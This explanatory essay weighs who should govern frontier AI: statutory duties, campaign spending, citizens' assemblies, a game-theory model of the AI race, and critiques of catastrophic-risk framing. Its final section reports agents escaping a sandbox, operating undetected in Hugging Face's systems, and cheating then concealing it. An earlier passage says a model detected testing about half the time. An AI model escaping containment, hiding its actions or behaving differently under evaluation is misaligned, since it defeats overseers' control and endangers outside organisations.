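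Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, thinks Congress can solve much of this problem by writing a different kind of law. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), published on 30 November, she argues that the usual approach of passing a vague law and leaving an independent agency to interpret it was already slow and open to industry capture. It has also become legally weaker, because the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law.

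Kornbluh would put specific duties in the statute itself, such as keeping a working off switch and reporting safety incidents. A company would have to prove that its model met safety standards, and independent testers would verify this. Technical and national security experts would write the standards by a set deadline. She cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

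If the agency missed a deadline, default rules in the statute would take effect. Congress used this method in 1984, when it banned companies from disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land after certain dates unless the regulator had set treatment standards. Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the AI rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss.

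The default rules would change who benefits from delay. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, whereas under Kornbluh's plan the default rules would stay in force if the agency was late. If those rules were strict, developers would have a reason to want the agency to have enough staff to act on time.

Her plan still depends on Congress passing a law. Specific duties can also go out of date. For example, a legislature that had copied OpenAI's 2023 list of dangers into law would have needed another vote to remove persuasion from it. Lawsuits can take years, so someone would still need the power to issue emergency orders.

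Lau and colleagues expect that state legislatures may move faster than Congress. California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. A federal ceiling on state rules would therefore restrict the legislatures that acted first.

### Can AI companies buy the result?

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, several times as much as the two AI networks combined. Voters cannot always see where campaign money comes from. The Intercept found that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

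A donor can also influence legislators without defeating them. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" politicians into avoiding AI regulation. A legislator who saw $8 million go into defeating Bores might decide not to write a similar law.

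Defenders of elections can point out how often the spending failed in 2026. Technology companies lost almost every ballot measure, though a group that opposes data centres estimates that they and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after heavy opposition from OpenAI's employees, NDTV Profit reports. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

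Money may have more influence once the election is over. A company needs only 41 senators to block a vote on a bill, while the bill's supporters need 60, plus a majority in the House and the president's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60-vote requirement after the election when he urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. Voters are also less likely to notice a committee rewriting a clause than an advertisement attacking a candidate.

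Supporters of stricter rules also receive industry money. Sledge reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Regulation that Public First's candidates support could suit Anthropic better than its rivals. But leaving release decisions to developers would not reduce the industry's influence, because developers would then write their own rules without having to persuade legislators.

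### One country's voters and the rest of the world

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so American voters have more power over frontier models than anyone else. But people in other countries face many of the same dangers and have to live with the US government's decisions not to regulate, even though they had no part in choosing that government. According to Kornbluh, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

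Supporters of elected control can reply that when a developer decides alone, no country's voters have a say. American voters would at least share many of the dangers with people in other countries. A rule that protected Americans from an AI-assisted epidemic would protect those people too, because diseases cross borders.

Interests differ more over cyberattacks. Americans might welcome a model that is very good at breaking into foreign computer systems, since their government could use it, while people in the target countries would want someone to stop its release. An American legislature would have little electoral reason to listen to them.

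Other governments can restrict a model only within their own territory, and developers in China or another country could continue despite American restrictions. The Sanders and Casar bill would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to stop other countries from building it. An agreement would need other governments' consent, while export controls would impose an American decision on people abroad.

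An international agreement would let voters in other democracies influence the rules through their own governments, but people under authoritarian governments would still have little say. Countries with leading AI companies would have the most bargaining power. Some people propose global citizens' assemblies to represent those whom national elections leave out.

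## The view that citizens chosen by lot should decide

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people picked by lottery, could do much of the work of politicians. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose an assembly to help set the pace of AI development worldwide. They want it to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

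Assemblies are fairly common on other subjects. DemocracyNext, a group that promotes them, says on its page *AI governance* that the OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021, on topics from abortion to infrastructure. A recent assembly in Connecticut recommended reforms to the state's property taxes, according to Connecticut Public's *We don't need politicians* (2026).

### How an assembly works

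Once the organisers have chosen a question and a population, they usually invite people at random, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the final group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The second lottery corrects for graduates, for example, being more likely to accept, but it cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a strong interest in technology.

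Members then hear from experts and from people with a stake in the decision. An assembly on AI and biology might question virologists, developers and patients waiting for new medicines. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, draft recommendations and vote on them. A specialist organisation often runs the process.

The effect of an assembly's vote depends on what its sponsor has promised. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened several of them.

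An assembly avoids some of the problems with elections. Its members consider a single question for weeks, and they have no seat to defend or campaign to fund. Lobbyists can still approach them, but a super PAC can't spend millions against them in advance because nobody knows their names until the draw.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, which rarely involves diagnosing an urgent technical problem. An assembly could therefore limit how much a new model may add to the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic. But it would have been the wrong body to determine whether GPT-6 Astra could break into hardened computer systems, a question that had to be worked out one night in August.

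This division of labour fits Dahl's argument that experts have no special authority over values. But members would still depend on experts for the facts, and if the experts disagreed as widely as they do about biological risk, members would have to decide whom to believe.

### A city judges genetic engineering

Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether lay people can judge a technical hazard. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one species into another. The mayor feared a plague. Scientists argued both sides in public, and some went to farmers' markets to demonstrate that their work was safe, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

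The city created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards, and the city council enacted rules in February 1977. The safeguards were very similar to those scientists had proposed at the Asilomar conference in California two years earlier.

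That similarity may mean that the members understood the evidence well enough to reach a sound answer of their own, or that they mostly ratified what the experts already wanted. Even in the second case, residents gained a hearing in which their neighbours could question the scientists and say no. Observer also credits the clear rules with drawing biotechnology companies to the city, although having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped.

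The city manager appointed the board, so the case is not evidence for lotteries. Cambridge's council could also enforce its rules because Harvard wanted to build inside the city. An assembly on AI would lack that advantage, since a frontier model can harm people in places that have no authority over its developer.

### The AI race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang start from a problem that arises even when everyone sees the danger. American developers say they cannot slow down because China would win, and each government fears giving the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang think this looks more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can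 leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. All of them would prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after a hare.

In an example with two labs and invented numbers, each lab gets 4 if both pace themselves, a lab that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lab that paces itself while the other races gets 0.

| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
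|---|---|---|
| **This lab paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 3 | 3 |

If the lab thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from pacing and 3 from racing, so it should pace only if *p* is above 3/4. A lab that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from pacing, so it races, even though the labs would be better off if they both paced.

Assurance can change the outcome without punishment. If inspections raise the lab's confidence that its rival will pace from 60% to 90%, the lab expects 3.6 from pacing and slows down. Inspections can also reduce the loss from misplaced trust. If they expose a cheating rival quickly enough for the lab to resume racing and get 2 rather than 0, the lab needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will pace.

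More players make trust harder. To be 75% sure that all four of its rivals will hold back, a lab would need to be about 93% sure of each one, assuming they decide independently.

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom every party trusts. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could provide the verification. But companies would hire those evaluators and set their risk thresholds, so a rival company would have little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government even less. A global assembly is meant to be the trusted witness. In an assembly of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population, about 170 members would come from China and 40 from the United States, so neither country could control the vote.

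### Do the real payoffs fit?

The argument fails if a lab gains most by racing while its rival paces. Suppose that outcome is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then beats pacing whatever the other lab does (5 against 4, or 3 against 0), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance would not help, because a lab certain that its rival would pace would still race to get the 5. To make it pace, someone would have to impose a penalty of more than 1 on racing.

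The payoffs also depend on how dangerous a lab thinks AI is. Suppose the 5 becomes 0 if racing ends in catastrophe. If the lab puts the chance of that above 20%, racing against a pacing rival is worth less than 4 on average, so the lab would rather pace too. A lab that sees little danger would still want to race, so two labs with the same commercial prospects could be playing different games.

Evidence from the companies is mixed on whether they face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This fits both games, since pacing alone is the worst result in each. A better test is what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals would pace. Amodei and Altman have both said they want to pace the frontier, which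 suggests a stag hunt. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that whenever a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. The chance to gain at a rival's expense is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma, and Meta's refusal to join in common standards suggests that at least one large developer would act on it.

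A stag hunt looks less likely between Washington and Beijing. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei writes that labs in democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to give up a lead, even if it can watch its rival closely. Still, President Xi said at the White House in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, so they may share an interest.

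Verification has limits too. Rodriguez says that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. Inspectors might still be able to check how much computing power a lab uses for training, which would give an assembly better evidence about whether labs were keeping to an agreed pace than about whether a particular model was safe.

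### How much power have sponsors given up?

AI companies have already asked the public for advice several times. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, for judging how much power such exercises transfer. The decision about how much danger to allow from new models illustrates how the levels differ.

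At level 0, the company sets the limit alone. At level 1, an assembly recommends a limit, which the company may follow or ignore. At level 2, the assembly writes a limit precise enough to use, and it takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the company cannot veto the result unless it proves infeasible, for example for legal or technical reasons. At level 4, the company also loses control over when to consult an assembly, because an event such as the planned deployment of a new model automatically starts a binding process. At level 5, democratic bodies decide when and how to hold these processes.

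A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a badly informed or unrepresentative group could bind everyone to a poor decision, so they assess the quality of the process separately. For example, the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual social media posts are at level 4 because they bind the company, but the board was not designed to represent the public.

The table lists four developer-sponsored exercises, drawing on Ovadya and colleagues and on Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Ovadya and colleagues rated the second and third exercises, and the other two ratings follow from their definitions. A "constitution" here is a document listing the principles that a company trains its model to follow.

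| Exercise | Who took part | Question | Result and what the sponsor did with it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, each with a grant | How could a company collect public views on the use of AI? | Prototype methods. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to matching OpenAI's reach | 1 at most |
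| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should a model follow? | A research model trained on the principles gave less biased answers in some areas. Anthropic used one clause to train a public model | Arguably 1 |
| Meta, Community Forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | More than 1,000 people from several countries each time | How should chatbots handle transparency, cultural differences and stored data? | Considered opinions that informed Meta's policies and products | 1 |
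| Anthropic, interviews by an AI (2025) | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How do people use AI, and what do they hope to use it for? | Individual answers without group discussion. A small internal team wrote Claude's next constitution | 1 at most |

None of these companies gave up the final say. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it might reject them. Instead, according to Landemore, the team that wrote the January 2026 constitution consulted Claude and a few outside specialists, but not the public.

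The companies also asked narrower questions, about how a chatbot should behave or how to collect opinions. They never asked how much danger the public would accept from a new model. A commentary reposted by The Living Library objects that AI companies care about design rather than regulation and hope to find one set of human values to build into their systems, when politics is "rarely that neat".

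The exercises do show that large online discussions are possible. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, in small groups, to discuss harassment on its virtual-reality platform. Landemore also takes the Anthropic result as evidence that public input can improve a model. That result is encouraging, but less biased answers are little evidence of how well the same people would set a limit on the risk of an epidemic.

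### Plans for a global assembly

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for random selection. By August 2026 Landemore feared there might not be time to build a full global assembly before it was needed, so she proposed three stages. In the first, ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months and report regional disagreements separately. In the second, people would discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

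The first stage has an obvious weakness, because the companies would own the models used to question people and summarise their replies. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with people surveyed in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. She suggests having models from several companies debate one another and recording their disagreements, though she concedes that a few labs would still control the models. She also replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But that exclusion did lasting harm before anyone corrected it, and a mistake about a dangerous model might be irreversible.

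This first stage is also hard to reconcile with the September essay. If evaluators engaged by the labs cannot reassure Beijing, a consultation that American companies ran on their own products would be unlikely to reassure it either. The consultation might help an assembly choose its topics, but the assembly would need its own staff and money to be the witness that Landemore and Tang want.

Other organisers have made less progress than their ambitions suggest. A 2024 discussion paper for a global assembly on AI included cheaper options, such as local dialogues on a common framework or using the standing citizens' assembly on climate to consider AI's environmental impact (Connected by Data, *OpenGovHub discussion*, 2024). *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that a global assembly was being set up, but that it would focus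 on climate first. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing community assemblies with its supporters.

A national body would be easier to organise. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 people, representative of the United States, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. Over two years, members could learn more than they could in a short assembly, though companies would also have longer to influence them.

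### Is another democratic body needed?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that most such decisions do not need special democratic approval, that participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions, and that it takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own. He also thinks popular decisions can be morally short-sighted and overlook important interests. He would rather democratize the agencies and officials that already govern.

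His first point is persuasive for most AI products. A music recommendation system, for example, does not need an assembly's approval. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for democratic control when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, when they cannot easily opt out, and when the stakes justify the cost. A model that could help someone start an epidemic meets all three conditions, and the examples Ovadya and colleagues give include the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models.

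The charge of duplication depends on what existing institutions can do. No American law gave a public body the power to stop Astra's release, so an assembly that set a limit would not have duplicated anyone's work. Himmelreich could answer that Congress should fill this gap itself, perhaps by strengthening CAISI. Ovadya and colleagues reply that regulation is necessary but slow, and that both companies and risks cross borders. But an assembly might not be quicker. Recruiting its members alone normally takes longer than the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, so an assembly would have to set its limits before a model was ready.

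The burden of taking part is a smaller problem for assemblies than for the mass participation Himmelreich has in mind. Only a few hundred people have to do much work, and organisers can pay them so that those with spare time and money do not dominate. But a small group chosen by lot has a weak mandate, because the public did not elect its members and cannot vote them out. People who never heard the evidence may see no reason to accept a verdict from strangers, even if the members closely resemble them.

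The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on temporary assemblies should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Parties, unions and campaign groups will still be there to defend or attack a rule after an assembly has disbanded. A referendum, as in Ireland, can partly solve this problem by letting the rest of the public accept or reject the assembly's conclusions, but it also brings back the campaign spending that the lottery avoided.

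### Who frames the question?

Whoever writes the question can shape the answer. If OpenAI asked an assembly which safeguards Astra needed before release, members could suggest improvements but would have no chance to say that nobody should release it. The choice of witnesses matters just as much. Members who hear first from a virologist worried about epidemics may decide differently from those who hear first from a cancer patient.

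Members of the proposed American council, for example, could only choose among constitutions written by others, including people at frontier AI companies, and experts from government and industry would compile the council's training material. Even if the council followed every rule, its members might never see the option that most of them would have preferred.

Organisers can reduce this risk by letting members call their own witnesses, rewrite the question and reject all the options. They can also publish the evidence so outsiders can check it for bias. Level 5 of the democracy scale would go furthest, by taking the choice of questions away from the sponsor. Companies and agencies also frame their own questions, usually in private, so a public process with these protections would be an improvement even if some bias remained.

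### Who would enforce the result?

Landemore accepts that no court could enforce a global AI constitution, but she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades to shame those who violate it. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential arrangements for chips and computing power, and she doubts the United States or its companies would risk that.

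The US government has shown little sign of fearing such a loss. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Landemore and Tang published their essay, it opposed a global regulatory body and urged countries to develop their own institutions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States is home to Nvidia and most of the leading AI developers, so other countries would struggle to punish it by withholding chips. Concern for reputation can take decades to change a government's conduct, and Landemore's reason for starting with a quick online consultation is that there may not be that much time.

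A legislature could give an assembly more power within its own borders. Congress, for example, could pass a law under which an assembly's limit on added risk takes effect unless both chambers reject it within 90 days, and an agency tests models against that limit. Elected representatives would keep a veto, but they would have to use it in public. The law would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which no global declaration could do. But the assembly would represent only Americans, so it could not be the neutral witness that Landemore and Tang hope Beijing would trust.

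## The view that the focus on catastrophic risk is unrepresentative or overstated

Developers, expert agencies, legislatures and citizens' assemblies would all have to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept from a new model. Two groups of critics object to starting with that question. One says a small community of researchers and donors chose which dangers count. The other says the danger is exaggerated, and that fear of it will give governments too much power or protect the largest companies from competition. Both complain about talk of human extinction, but the first group usually wants more regulation of AI and the second usually wants less.

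### The techno-utopian approach

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised existential risk studies, the academic field that examines threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Both worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A revised version, published as a book chapter, argues that the field relies on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

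Transhumanism is the view that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, perhaps by living far longer or existing as digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so a future with more happy people is better. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some decisions, effects on the far future should outweigh effects on people alive now.

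These beliefs can change a calculation enormously, even when the probabilities stay the same. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers helped found the field, in which a 1% chance of a future containing 10⁵⁴ people amounts to an expected 10⁵² lives. Suppose a project reduces the risk of losing this future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or one in 10²⁰. If future people count equally, the project is worth 10³² lives. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction in their risk of death is worth less than one ten-billionth of a life.

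Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey measured the views of the world's population, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas.

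Critics have better evidence about who works in the field and who funds it. Most of its researchers are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money comes from very rich donors. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy, which the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

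### How a definition can carry values

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes both extinction and any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that under this definition, a billion years of humanity living sustainably and fairly without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

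The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk more neutrally, as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He wants people to make the world safe first, and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first having some idea of what it is. Someone who hopes that people will settle other planets may see a permanent halt to AI development as a disaster, while someone else may see it as a sensible precaution.

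The same assumptions can affect advice about AI. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet Cremer and Kemp say his book recommends research into safe general AI instead of delaying, stopping or democratically controlling its development. They suspect this recommendation rests on an assumption that somebody will build the technology anyway. Their counterexample is a 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research into military control of the weather. This suggests governments can hold back a technology, but weather weapons were never expected to be as profitable as AI.

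Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of a catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also want researchers to state their assumptions and recruit colleagues with different values. In their view, any policies the researchers recommend should go through citizens' assemblies and then to a wider group of ordinary people for approval, because those people will bear the risk.

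Cremer and Kemp also expect this to produce better decisions. Voters who could die in a catastrophe are unlikely to accept a plan that sacrifices a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. Citing Hong and Page, they add that diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than groups of individually better problem-solvers. Hong and Page used mathematical theory and computer simulations, so their work is weak evidence that an assembly would judge a biological threat better than virologists.

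### Harms that people already suffer

Other critics focus on the harm AI is already doing to people. In Scientific American in 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination the real threat, as opposed to an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". AI agents have since broken into outside companies, which makes it harder to separate real dangers from imagined ones, but the harms Bender and Hanna listed are still just as serious.

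Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, took future dangers more seriously in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They observed that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both current and potential dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach means studying an AI system together with the social systems around it.

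The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk supports this point. The experts' lower estimate depended partly on sellers of genetic material carrying out screening, and a regulator could learn nothing about those sellers by testing only the model.

Policymakers have also disagreed about what "safety" covers. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination and bias as safety problems, with California's SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the most powerful models.

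Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group, told the radio programme Between The Lines in 2026 that her organisation had not focused on AI systems that improve themselves. It studies people's experience of technology "that's already in their lives". But she attributes both kinds of danger to companies under pressure, which make decisions too quickly to ask whether they should go ahead at all.

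Bogen wants regulation to strengthen independent testing, because the public currently has to take developers' word that their products are safe. She thinks the companies' offer to admit outside evaluators is a good start, but asks what the evaluators will look for and what will happen if they find something. She also says that rules for individual models cannot deal with AI's wider effects on society.

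A body that considered only catastrophes would miss some serious harms. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire, discusses the Hugging Face break-in alongside a lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son used a Character.ai chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Google and Character.ai agreed to settle the case in January 2026. A single death falls far below the bar for harm in OpenAI's legal framework. The scholar would instead base regulation on the interests that AI can threaten, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety.

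Many campaigners now worry about both present and future harm. A veteran of social-justice movements writes in Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* that he considered AI a secondary issue until the 2026 break-ins made the danger concrete. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former US official Susan Rice, calls for a pause in the race to superintelligence. It also calls for companies to test whether their products increase suicidal thoughts, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

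*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between types of harm. This is sensible, but an agency with limited staff would still have to choose between, say, investigating wrongful arrests and preparing for an unlikely epidemic, which requires someone to decide how much each matters.

### Does it matter who raised the alarm?

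Defenders of existential risk studies can reply that a research field does not have to represent everyone. People who care most about the far future are most likely to study it, just as people who care most about animals are most likely to study animal welfare. Governments hear from many other groups before they act.

That is a good defence of the research, but it is weaker when the researchers' priorities affect people who never agreed to them. A developer can act on its own ranking of dangers without convincing a legislature, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework.

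A second reply is that nearly everyone wants to avoid mass death. A person who has never thought about 10⁵⁴ future people can still want to prevent an epidemic that kills a million. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give reasons to avoid extinction. Their criticism of the field's definitions therefore has little force against a rule that limits deaths among people alive today, and more against the argument that the world must accept a dangerous technology for the sake of a magnificent future.

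Advocates can also be unrepresentative and still be right. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that a belief's popularity does not settle whether it is true. The scientists who proposed the Asilomar safeguards for genetic engineering were not representative of the public, but the Cambridge review board recommended very similar ones. If a narrow group raises an alarm, others have good reason to check its assumptions, but they still need to look at the evidence.

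A longtermist might fairly add that elections are unrepresentative too, because people not yet born cannot vote. But future people have not chosen today's researchers to speak for them either, and nobody can ask them whether they would prefer space settlement or a quieter life on Earth.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both consider AI a serious threat to humanity.

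LeCun argues that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did what people had asked them to, and he blames badly designed sandboxes instead (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). He believes companies can prevent such incidents, and worries more about dominant companies shaping regulation to suit themselves. His new company is developing an alternative to the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so he has a commercial interest in the debate.

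Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a fuller case, though its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI. They are used to examining environmentalists' predictions of disaster, and think warnings about AI often leave out the steps between a new ability and a catastrophe. They accept that people could use AI to do terrible damage, but say talk of extinction has distracted from that risk.

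They cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A government should try to prevent such a war even if it poses no risk of extinction.

The writers also call "misalignment" incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions not to hack a website. But if alignment means behaving as the developer intends, both models are misaligned, since the developer wanted neither result. The writers have a better point when they ask whose intentions a model should follow, because armies, for instance, want AI weapons that kill people.

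### Fear and emergency powers

Even people who take the danger seriously can fear the response to it. An essay in the Winter 2025 issue of New Humanist describes how a panic can produce bad law. In its account, experts warn of disaster, and legislators who want to be seen to act pass a hasty law that remains in force after the fear has faded.

The technology investor Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that fear could lead to overregulation of AI. In 2024 researchers proposed an international system to monitor the computing power used to train advanced models. Thiel saw this as a plan for totalitarian control. He has invested in AI companies, including OpenAI, so he has a financial reason to oppose regulation. But the researchers had themselves warned that their system could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

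Cremer and Kemp share this fear, although they think catastrophic risk deserves serious study. They call governments' tendency to seize extra powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpin the country's surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led Americans to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has suggested that some future technologies might require worldwide surveillance, possibly with everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones.

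Emergency powers may not work. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. This does not prove the powers caused the deaths, since governments may also use them when a response is already going badly.

Some campaigners want emergency powers over AI. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) calls for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. A president could abuse this power, but passing the law before a crisis would give legislators time to define the trigger, set a time limit and let courts review each use. They are less likely to add these safeguards during a crisis.

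Libertarians also object to powers that are not limited to emergencies. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) attacks Josh Hawley's proposed evaluation programme because, on its reading, the Energy Department could nationalise a developer's technology if the department judged certain disasters likely enough. Reason expects fewer people to work on advanced AI if success could mean losing their company.

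Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argues that when basic freedoms are at stake, people who want the state to intervene must prove their case. That is a reasonable demand of someone proposing mass surveillance. The argument is less persuasive as a defence of releasing a dangerous model, because the developer is also imposing a risk on other people, who may lose their lives or savings if the developer is wrong.

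Sceptics add, much as Cohere did, that alarm can help established companies. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a Substack newsletter post by AI Central, argues that the audits and testing rules that leading developers backed after the Hugging Face break-in would not fix the poor containment that made the break-in possible. But an auditor could in principle inspect a sandbox, so this is a reason to write better rules.

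### What the 2026 break-ins show

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing agents with important safeguards switched off. According to AI Central, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's systems, escaped the sandbox and operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days. Common Dreams reports that nobody noticed them moving through OpenAI's research network. It also reports that Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, later acknowledged that their own models had escaped.

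The sceptics explain this differently. LeCun says the agents did what people had asked, while the Breakthrough writers say they violated instructions and covered up cheating. Both accounts can be true if the agents pursued the goal OpenAI had set but used methods it had not authorised. The Breakthrough writers add that training had rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it.

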